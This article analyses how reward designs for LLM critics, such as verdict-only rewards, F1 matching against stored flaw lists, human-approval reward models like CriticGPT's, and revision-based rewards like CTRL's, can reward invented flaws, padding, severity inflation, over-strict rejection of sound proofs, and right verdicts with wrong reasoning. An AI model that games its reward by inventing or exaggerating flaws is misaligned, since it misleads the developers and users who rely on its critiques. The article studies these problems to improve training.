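Wang and colleagues trained critics that compare two answers and choose the better one. Before training, they tested existing models on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and explained why. They measured how often a model made the right choice but gave a critique that didn't agree with the human explanation. The rate was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small model trained for such comparisons.

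In one of their examples, the critic compares two answers about what caused the French Revolution. It declares both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. A rule that rewards the right verdict gives the critic full marks even though it missed those errors.

Guessing could account for much of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the better answer in HelpSteer3 about 82% of the time. A model that knew the better answer in 64% of pairs and flipped a coin for the rest would also be right 82% of the time, and 22% of its right choices would be lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues found hardly any right answers with wrong reasoning on ordinary maths problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

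The cause is probably the small number of possible verdicts, since the problem also occurs when a model only has to accept or reject a proof. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics, with experts' notes on their errors. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% of the flawed proofs received both a rejection and an explanation that agreed with the experts' notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

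Both measurements depend on what the people wrote. If a critic points out a real flaw that the reviewer didn't mention, Wang and colleagues may count its critique as flawed. Their percentages also include critiques that consist of true but trivial remarks, so they aren't rates of invented flaws.

### Comparing claimed flaws with a stored list

Human critiques make a weak checker much more useful. In the test on 49 critiques described earlier, Wang and colleagues also had the three models compare the main points of each critique with those of a human one, using F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the labels rose from 73% to 92%, GPT-5 mini's from 49% to 86% and GPT-4o mini's from 27% to 73%. The checker only has to recognise whether two critiques make the same point, instead of working out what is wrong with the answer.

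The critic's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Unlike the product in DeepSeekMath-V2, this sum still gives a full point for a right choice backed entirely by invented flaws.

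F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a critique makes $k$ claims, the stored list has $n$ flaws and $m$ of them match, then precision is $m/k$, recall is $m/n$ and

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{k+n}$$

Suppose the stored list for `mean_rating` contains only the bug on line 6, because the reviewer didn't notice the leftover `print` or didn't bother to mention it. Measured against this list, five possible critiques would get these results:

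| Claims in the critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line 6, leftover `print` | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Line 6, division by zero | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Line 6, leftover `print`, variable name, division by zero | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Leftover `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on recall alone gives the first four critiques the same score, which is why it led to the padding described earlier. F1 discourages long lists, but it gives the same score to the critique that reports the real leftover `print` and the one that reports an invented division by zero. Neither report matches a known flaw, so both count as false.

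An incomplete list therefore makes a critic hold back real flaws. A simpler rule gives one point for each claim on the list and subtracts one for each claim that isn't. If the list contains 60% of the real flaws and never matches an invented one, $t$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0 in the earlier formula. Reporting a flaw then raises the critic's expected reward only if it is more than 83% sure that the flaw is real. If the list contains less than half of the real flaws, reporting lowers its reward on average even when it is certain. In practice the critic can do better by learning to predict which kinds of flaw reviewers tend to write down, reporting those, and leaving out the kinds reviewers tend to miss.

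Wang and colleagues soften the penalty by having the comparing model first drop nitpicks from both critiques. The critic is then not penalised for a minor remark that the reviewer left out, if the model recognises it as minor, but is still penalised for reporting a serious flaw that the reviewer missed.

The 0.5 threshold also lets a critic invent some flaws without losing its bonus. A critic that matches every point on a list of $n$ flaws keeps the bonus as long as it makes fewer than $3n$ claims. If the reviewer made three points, the critic can match all three, add five invented flaws and still reach an F1 of 6/11, or about 0.55. Within that limit, an invented flaw lowers the reward only if it leads to the wrong choice.

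Matching each stored point to at most one claim would remove the incentive to repeat a criticism, which the critic learned to do late in training. In the previous section's example, the four copies would count as one match and three failures, and F1 would fall to 0.25. Wang and colleagues instead told the comparing model to look for repetition, which works only as long as that model detects it.

The human critiques helped despite these weaknesses. Across seven sets of comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter critic trained with the full method chose the better answer 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus even when the choice was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' case for separate rewards, but the difference is only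 0.6 points, and the experiments aren't directly comparable because theirs split the verdict and the explanation into different training tasks.

Choosing the better answer tests the critiques only indirectly. For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers, making only the changes a critique called for. On the HumanEval+ programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were right with critiques from the full method, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a critic trained on choices alone. That critic also relied more on general words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". In this experiment, training on choices alone seems to have produced vague critiques at least as much as false ones.

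### Expert notes and sound proofs

Kong and colleagues combine a stored list of flaws with a second model. Their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, receives an expert's notes on each proof and grades the critic's analysis by how well it matches them. The experts record every error in the proof and separate fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. Many earlier datasets record only the first error, so a critic graded against them would lose reward for reporting any later one.

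When grading critiques with an expert's notes, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. As a critic without the notes, it rejected only 38.7% of flawed proofs, and only 32.0% with a satisfactory explanation. A model can therefore use an expert's notes to grade critiques reliably even if it would miss most of the errors itself.

They then trained a 35-billion-parameter critic in stages and tested it on 94 proofs that it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right:

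| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for agreement with expert notes | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| The same, with more hard proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, accepting a proof only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

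Training on verdicts alone made the critic better at rejecting flawed proofs, but it also raised the share of sound proofs it rejected from about 24% to 34.5%. Grading the explanations further improved error detection and left the rate of false alarms almost unchanged. Adding hard proofs, most of them flawed, made false alarms much more common, as predicted earlier for training sets in which almost every answer is flawed. False alarms finally fell when Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 sound proofs, which they made by having models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions. With only 94 test proofs, differences of a point or two mean little, but the drop to 56.8% and the recovery to 81.4% are far larger.

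A critic can reject a sound proof without inventing a flaw. Kong and colleagues examined why GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model had treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. In the terms used here, these are nitpicks and severity inflation. A meta-verifier that checked only whether each claimed flaw exists would accept many of them.

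Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, noticed the same tendency without training a critic. Their system prompts an existing model to write a proof, criticise it and revise it. With each of three models, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The critic has to classify every flaw it reports as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap. Huang and Yang remark that a reported critical error "may not always be critical", though it almost always calls for some revision, and that some reported gaps are too trivial for a mathematician to mind. These are impressions from long use, and Huang and Yang give no error rates.

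The classification also affects what the critic checks next. Under the prompt, the critic must assume that a step with a justification gap is true and continue checking from there, but after a critical error it must skip every later step that depends on the error. A critic that reports a small gap as a critical error may therefore never examine the rest of the argument, so exaggerating severity can cause missed flaws as well as unnecessary alarm.

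The system can tolerate many false alarms because no model learns from them. An optional step reviews each reported problem and deletes the mistaken ones. The model that wrote the proof may also disagree with a criticism, and the prompt then encourages it to make the disputed passage clearer.

### Repeated passes

Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if the critic passes it eight times out of eight. Huang and Yang require five passes. The aim is to catch errors that the critic overlooks on most attempts, but every additional pass is also another opportunity for a false alarm. If each pass has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

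$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

A critic with a modest false alarm rate would therefore reject about a third of all sound proofs. With five passes it would reject 23%. A developer could instead reject a proof only when at least two passes object. The table compares these rules, assuming independent passes that each find a particular real error 20% of the time:

| Rule | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected |
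|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5% | 20% |
| Any of eight passes objects | 34% | 83% |
| At least two of eight passes object | 6% | 50% |

The real passes were far from independent. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, requiring eight passes lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If each sound proof had the same independent 81.4% chance on every pass, only 19% would have survived all eight. The critic evidently objected to the same proofs repeatedly and accepted the others almost every time.

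This reduced the downside of the extra passes, but it also limited their benefit. The share of flawed proofs accepted fell from 23% to 15%, whereas with eight independent passes it would have fallen to almost zero. Repetition helps when the critic catches an error on only some attempts, but not when the same misunderstanding makes it miss the error every time.

Shao and colleagues went furthest, running their search until a proof passed 64 checks or the system had completed 16 rounds of revision. If each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, fewer than 4% of sound proofs would pass all 64. The system found such proofs for the problems it fully solved, and mathematicians confirmed them. But it kept revising proofs until the critic stopped reporting flaws, so its success doesn't show how often the critic rejects an ordinary sound proof.

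### Who checks the meta-verifier

A meta-verifier is also a checker with its own rates $t$ and $f$, so the arithmetic of the previous section applies to it. Shao and colleagues argue that its task is easier than the critic's, because judging a reported problem takes less work than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. That is plausible, but the 49 critiques labelled by Wang and colleagues show that models without special training can be bad at it. Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier, but they don't report how often it accepts an invented flaw, which determines whether inventing flaws increases the critic's reward.

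Shao and colleagues later trained one model both to find flaws in proofs and to review reports of flaws, then used it to label new proofs. The model analysed each proof many times and reviewed each analysis that reported a problem. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that majority votes of reviewers upheld enough analyses with that score. It received 1 if they upheld no reported problem. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human experts. If the reviewers consistently accept a certain kind of invented flaw, the procedure can label a sound proof as flawed, and the next critic then loses reward for accepting that proof. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no numbers.

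A meta-verifier with fixed parameters can also become less accurate as the critic's writing changes. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only 36,255 of their 164,062 training comparisons, so for the rest they trained a model to predict the reward that a human critique would have produced. When they froze this model, its accuracy declined as the critic trained. Updating it at every step with new critiques of the 36,255 comparisons kept its accuracy high. They also kept the check on the critic's choice. Using the predicted reward alone gave slightly better results on average for one base model. But for another, accuracy on RewardBench 2, one of the seven sets of comparisons, was 35.6%, compared with 52.0% when they used both.

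Zhang and colleagues avoid a second model by asking for an explanation that can be checked with a formula. Their critic draws a box around the faulty part of an image, and the reward is the area where this box overlaps a stored one, divided by the total area the two cover. If the stored box takes up a tenth of the image, a box around the whole image earns only 0.1, so drawing an unnecessarily large box lowers the reward. The critics did as well on a test of visual judgement as critics that explained themselves in words to a model. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method inherently prevents reward hacking is too strong, because a critic can mark the right place and be wrong about what is the matter with it. The method also requires someone to have drawn the correct box, and the location of an error in a proof or a program seldom settles whether the criticism is true.

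The reward records can't settle the matter either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer can observe during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts. With critics, this is because a real flaw and an invented one that the meta-verifier accepts are both recorded as successes, and both raise the average reward. Moya and colleagues therefore add outside audits, in which someone determines whether a sample of responses is correct, and use the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, auditing only some of the responses reduced the accepted errors and made correct responses more common. For a critic, the audit would have to include claims that the meta-verifier accepted, because the critic already loses reward for invented flaws that the meta-verifier rejects.

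## Paying for approval by human raters

Many tasks have no stored list of flaws, and expert notes cost too much to collect for every answer. A developer can instead apply RLHF to critiques, by asking people which ones they prefer and rewarding the critic for writing more like those.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters read several critiques of the same answer and say which are better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each critique a score. In the most common version, the probability that raters prefer critique A to critique B is

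$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If raters prefer A three times out of four, the fitted gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as the critic's reward, including for critiques that no person has read.

The reward model can learn that false claims are bad only from their effect on raters' choices. Suppose two critiques are identical except that one includes an invented flaw. Raters who notice that the flaw is invented always pick the other critique, and the rest pick the longer one with probability $h$. If raters notice a share $d$ of such inventions, they pick the longer critique in a share $(1-d)h$ of comparisons.

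A randomized trial gives a rough idea of $h$. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, and nearly tripled their average length, from 268 words to 755. They added only empty text, such as repeated summaries and copies of the paper's abstract. They then showed 458 reviewers either the original or the long version. The long versions scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. In a random pairing of ratings, the long version came out ahead 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. The effect was largest on the question of whether the review covered everything it should. With $h = 0.64$, the reward model would learn the following:

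| Inventions that raters notice | Comparisons the padded critique wins | Score gained by adding the invented flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | +0.58 |
| 10% | 58% | +0.31 |
| 22% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 32% | −0.75 |

A critic would therefore earn more reward by inventing flaws if raters noticed fewer than about 22% of them. The trial's padding contained no new criticisms, so the true threshold for critics could be higher or lower.

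Raters will notice some invented flaws far more often than others. Anyone who reads line 10 of `mean_rating` can dismiss the claimed division by zero in seconds. A critique of encryption code published by McAleese and colleagues is much harder to assess. One comment warns that importing a library under the name `Crypto` risks a clash with an older, insecure library. Another warns that the code ignores an authentication tag, which would show whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note in the caption that at least one of the critique's comments is invented, but they don't identify it. To judge these two comments, a rater would have to know how the library is packaged and what the tag is for. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to penalize careless inventions while still rewarding obscure ones.

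*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias towards longer responses in the preference data. It also argues that correcting one bias can push the model towards another. For instance, a critic penalized for length might make fewer but more alarming claims.

### CriticGPT

The best-documented critic trained on human approval is CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI described in June 2024. McAleese and colleagues trained it to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They asked contractors to insert bugs into this code by hand, then describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They collected some of these bugs adversarially, by having contractors look for bugs that an existing critic would miss.

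OpenAI says that the person who planted a bug also compared the critiques of the altered code. This rater already knew of at least one real flaw that a good critique should report, but any other claim in the critique still needed checking.

The rating form used a scale from 1 to 7 and asked separately whether the critique

- included the planted bug,
- missed any clear and severe problem,
- contained at least one nitpick,
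- contained at least one "FAKE PROBLEM".

The form also asked how concise the critique was and, finally, how good it was compared with the others. The instructions told raters to favour accurate and concise critiques. So raters had to think about false claims before giving an overall rating, and they had a reason to mark down a padded list. If the form had asked only about missed problems, longer lists would have had a clear advantage, because McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug.

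Planted bugs also made the ratings more consistent. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary, poorly rated code was better, but agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it. A version of CriticGPT trained without planted bugs did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

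Other studies find similar disagreement. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) had three people sort 60 code review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. When two of Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators ranked the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. If these disagreements were random, they would only weaken the reward. For example, if careful raters would choose the more accurate of two critiques 80% of the time, but 40% of ratings were coin flips, that share would fall to 68% and the gap between the two critiques' scores would fall from 1.39 to 0.75. Raters who chose the longer critique when unsure would do more damage.

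### What raters preferred

Two accounts of CriticGPT's main result seem to conflict. The abstract of the paper by McAleese and colleagues says that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement gives the same percentage for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are right. The paper's appendix lists the two comparisons separately, and they happen to round to the same number:

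| Comparison, on naturally occurring bugs | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unassisted people | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against unassisted people | 60.4% |

The "naturally occurring" bugs are errors that ChatGPT made itself and an earlier rater had caught. They were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones. The paper's 69% confidence intervals extend two or three points on either side of each figure.

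CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT's, but many more than those written by people. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones, so higher approval does not imply higher precision. Their preference may have been sensible, since CriticGPT also caught more bugs, and a reader might accept a false alarm in exchange for a real warning. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but raters chose their critiques over those of unassisted people no more often than they chose CriticGPT's.

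McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever the critic claimed a problem, a person who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

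The critic helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate check that wasn't limited to such answers. Some reviewers may also have believed false claims. In the other 76% of cases, the claimed flaw was false or too small to change the rating much, or the reviewer wasn't convinced.

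### Training made the critic more cautious

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's critiques shorter, though it should have made them longer if approval rewards long lists. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the search procedure described below, was more conservative, with much higher precision than ChatGPT and critiques that could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. When the researchers sampled critiques for the search, this version's typically had about four claims, compared with about six for ChatGPT's.

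McAleese and colleagues attribute the loss of recall partly to the critic's caution, but also note that ChatGPT had received much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, the critic had higher precision and recall. The researchers also observed that the critic learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so planted bugs have the same drawback as an incomplete list of known flaws.

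CriticGPT is good evidence that rewarding approval doesn't always make a critic invent more flaws. The conditions were favourable, though. The raters were experienced programmers who knew about one real bug in advance and were asked about false claims on the rating form.

Developers who replace these raters with a model lose some of that protection. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) examined a critic trained on a language model's preferences between critiques. It reports case studies in which the critic's critiques were often richer and more thorough, but its suggestions tended to be vague and it was occasionally wrong about the error. The case studies give no error rate. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 tended to give longer and more elaborate critiques higher scores. The study didn't vary length experimentally, so the longer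 critiques may simply have been better. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model that graded feedback on students' work rated model-written feedback higher than human raters did, including on how well it identified problems, and rated feedback from teaching assistants lower than the human raters did.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to recover some of the missed bugs without training a new critic. They did this with Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which generates many critiques and uses the reward model to choose among them. Each of CriticGPT's comments refers to a highlighted passage of the answer, and the search works as follows:

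1. The program starts the critique with the mark that opens a highlight. This forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each kept version if it is only a closing remark, then opens another highlight. The critic continues each version in four different ways, making eight new critiques.
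4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has done four rounds in all.

The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, for a total of 28. The program then returns the critique with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda k$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $k$ is the number of highlights and $\lambda$ is a constant chosen by the developer. Take three candidates with made-up scores:

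| Highlights | Reward model's score | Total at $\lambda = 0$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.3$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | **2.3** | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

As $\lambda$ rises, the selected critique goes from two comments to four and then to six. An extra comment is kept if it lowers the reward model's score by less than $\lambda$. Every claim, real or invented, therefore earns a small bonus, and the reward model must subtract more than that to exclude a bad one. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and found that longer critiques were comprehensive more often but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. They say they don't know which trade-off would help raters most.

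The critic doesn't learn from this bonus, because the search happens after training and doesn't change the critic's parameters. A developer who finds the critiques too speculative can lower $\lambda$ the same day. But because highlights are forced, all 28 candidates comment on at least one passage, so the search can't return an empty critique for a clean answer, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A developer who expects many clean answers would need a separate rule for discarding critiques, such as a minimum score. The reward model seems informative enough for this, since McAleese and colleagues found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they put the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first.

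The search also showed that the reward model alone couldn't make a critic precise. Using the same reward model to select among ChatGPT's critiques improved comprehensiveness, but precision never reached CriticGPT's level. Selecting the best candidate has limited benefit if most of the candidates contain false claims.

### People filtering the critic's claims

In a human–critic team, a person starts from the critic's draft and can delete, rewrite or add comments. On naturally occurring bugs, these teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. The teams' rate of invented bugs and nitpicks fell between the human rate and CriticGPT's, so they removed some false claims but let others through. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone, but contained fewer false claims than those from any version of the model with similar comprehensiveness,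 whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Code authors do similar filtering when they decide which comments to act on. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which sorted 18,000 code reviews by theme, found that AI reviewers focused too much on lower-priority concerns. But 46.1% of the AI comments that authors accepted were about correctness and reliability, close to the 44.4% in human reviews. This suggests that authors are good at discarding nitpicks, which takes little more than a sense of what matters, but it doesn't show that they are equally good at spotting plausible false claims.

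Filtering also takes time, and it can't reveal a bug that the critic never mentioned. In the developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of respondents said AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time.

A model's suggestions can influence the people who check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave some of their 410 annotators labels suggested by a model. The suggestions made these annotators more confident but no faster, and the annotators adopted so many of them that the distribution of labels changed. The tasks were subjective and several labels could be reasonable, so the effect may be smaller for bugs. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after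 seeing invented bugs. If such labels are then used to train a generator, the critic's invented bugs lower the reward for good answers.

McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on problems where they knew the right answer. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers think the critics couldn't find the bugs. They had sampled many solutions to get such difficult pairs, but used only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search. So people can strongly prefer a critic's writing even when it doesn't measurably improve their decisions, at least on problems this hard.

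### Do raters reward exaggeration?

There is little direct evidence on severity. McAleese and colleagues published a sample critique in which CriticGPT overstates a problem. The code was supposed to open a file only if it was in a permitted directory. CriticGPT found a real security hole in the code's path check, but then complained that opening the file in read-only mode could create unintended vulnerabilities, although the request didn't involve writing to it. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often such exaggeration occurred before or after training, so the sample can't show that the reward caused it.

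The rating form would have done little to discourage exaggeration, because it has no question about whether a critique describes a problem as worse than it is. If the critic called the leftover `print` in `mean_rating` a critical security hole, a rater could truthfully say that the problem is not fake, and might not recognise it as a nitpick either. Only the overall rating could then penalise the exaggeration.

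Model-written reviews often seem harsher than human ones. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, matched AI comments on 20 computer architecture papers with 576 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The severity labels differed in 332 cases, with the AI's label more severe in 233 and less severe in 99. But a language model had assigned the labels for the human comments after reading them. The AI reviewers were also ordinary models following prompts, with no extra training on approval of their reviews, so the study can't show whether approval caused the difference in severity.

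People can notice when a critique exaggerates minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses about human and AI reviews at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference where every paper that reached full review also received an AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22. More than half found the AI reviews useful, and about a fifth did not. The people who chose to respond may not be typical. If a developer trained a critic on overall impressions like these, raters' approval of its thoroughness could easily outweigh their objections to its exaggerations.

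People with no stake in an answer may not rate a critique higher just because it is harsh. Goldberg and colleagues found no strong trend between how favourable a review was and the rating disinterested evaluators gave it. But authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower, on the seven-point scale, than comparable reviews that recommended accepting it. A developer who asks people to rate critiques of their own work might therefore end up with a critic that is too lenient.

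However, a recommendation to reject differs from an exaggerated claim. None of these studies showed raters the same real flaw described once in measured words and once in alarming ones. That experiment would be inexpensive and would directly measure how much approval an exaggeration gains.

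## Paying for what an outside test confirms

Test results don't depend on how persuasive a critique is, unlike raters' approval. Some developers therefore reward a critic when the generator produces code that passes the tests after reading the critique. Others have the critic name an input it expects the code to fail on, then run the code on that input.

### Rewarding a successful revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL on programming problems. The generator writes a program, and the critic replies with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, without being able to run the code. The same generator, whose parameters stay fixed, then revises its program. If $y$ is the revised program, the critic's reward is

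$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes all the tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The critique affects the reward only through what the generator does after reading it.

Few critiques from an untrained critic lead to a successful revision, so Xie and colleagues first trained the critic by imitation. They ran each program and gave a model a hint based on the result. If the program passed, they advised the model to praise it briefly. If it failed completely, they advised the model to ask for a fresh start, and if it failed in part, they supplied the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The critic then learned to write the resulting critiques without seeing the hints. In the second stage, they trained the critic by reinforcement learning, using GRPO with groups of eight critiques.

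They tested the critic on CodeContests, a collection of hard competition problems. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of them at the first attempt. One round of criticism and revision had these effects:

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong | Share of right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
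| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |

The third and fourth columns are shares of all problems, which makes the damage look small. The last column divides the fourth by the 7.88% that were correct initially. After imitation training, the critic broke more than a third of the correct programs, even though it had learned from critiques written with knowledge of the test results. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about one in nine. Five rounds of criticism and revision raised the share of solved problems to 16.24% without, on balance, breaking any more correct programs. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator, raising its share of solved problems from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round, but it broke about 12% of GPT-4o's correct programs.

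A program that passes its tests usually has no flaw that a critic needs to report, so most of these breakages probably came from false criticism or nitpicks. The generator may also have introduced errors while revising. Xie and colleagues don't separate these causes.

### Invented flaws that lead to right programs

The tests check the revised program, so a critique can earn the full reward even if all its claims are false. If the generator's first attempt is wrong, an invented flaw may prompt the generator to start over, and the new attempt may succeed. If the first attempt is right, an invented flaw does not lower the critic's reward unless the generator breaks the program in response.

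One sample critique published by Xie and colleagues comes close to this. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The generator's program correctly counts the substrings that meet each condition, then adds the two totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both. The critique mentions this overlap vaguely, but it also falsely claims that the program fails to consider every substring, and it recommends checking them all with nested loops. A program written that way would give the right answer, though more slowly, and the reward would be 1 if the program finished in time.

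Other measurements are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Programs revised with CTRL had an average similarity to the originals of 0.313, compared with 0.482 when the generator criticised itself. On LiveCodeBench, the programs revised with CTRL timed out in 16.61% of cases, compared with 10.54% for first attempts. But large rewrites are sometimes the right remedy, and Xie and colleagues attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive solutions.

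How often invention pays depends again on the share of wrong answers, $m$. Suppose the critic can't tell whether a program is right. Let $g$ be the chance that an invented flaw leads the generator from a wrong program to a right one, and $q$ the chance that it makes the generator break a right program. If the generator leaves its program alone when the critic reports nothing, inventing a flaw raises the average reward when

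$$mg > (1-m)q$$

On CodeContests, $m$ is about 0.92. The critics in the table turned between 2.5% and 5.1% of the wrong programs into right ones, so we can set $g = 0.04$. Inventing a flaw then raises the critic's expected reward unless $q$, the share of right programs that the generator breaks, is nearly half. If only 34% of the answers were wrong, inventing a flaw would lower the expected reward once $q$ exceeded about 2%. A critic that can find the real bug still does better by reporting it, because a specific correction is much more likely to work than a fresh attempt.

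Subtracting the first program's score from the reward doesn't solve the problem. When the critiques being compared are all about the same program, the same number comes off every reward, so the differences between them stay the same. *ReCrit* notes that a reward for the final answer alone can't distinguish a right answer abandoned after criticism from one that was wrong throughout. Among critiques of the same right answer, the critic does lose reward if it leads the generator to abandon that answer, but it still loses nothing for a false claim that the generator ignores.

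*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a narrower rule. A critique earns reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator follows it, and the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed. A critic that invented a flaw would earn nothing, even if the generator started over and happened to write something better. But a person or model must then judge whether the weakness was real, and the tests were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

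### Critics that help without judging better

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how revision rewards affect a critic's verdicts. They trained 3-billion-parameter critics on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and compared three rewards. The first was the correctness of the revised answer, as in CTRL. The second was the change in correctness from the original answer to the revised one. The third gave 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and 0 when the revised answer was wrong.

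The first two rewards produced overly conservative critics, which spoiled fewer right answers but hardly improved at getting wrong ones corrected. The third produced an aggressive critic, which got more wrong answers corrected but still risked spoiling right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

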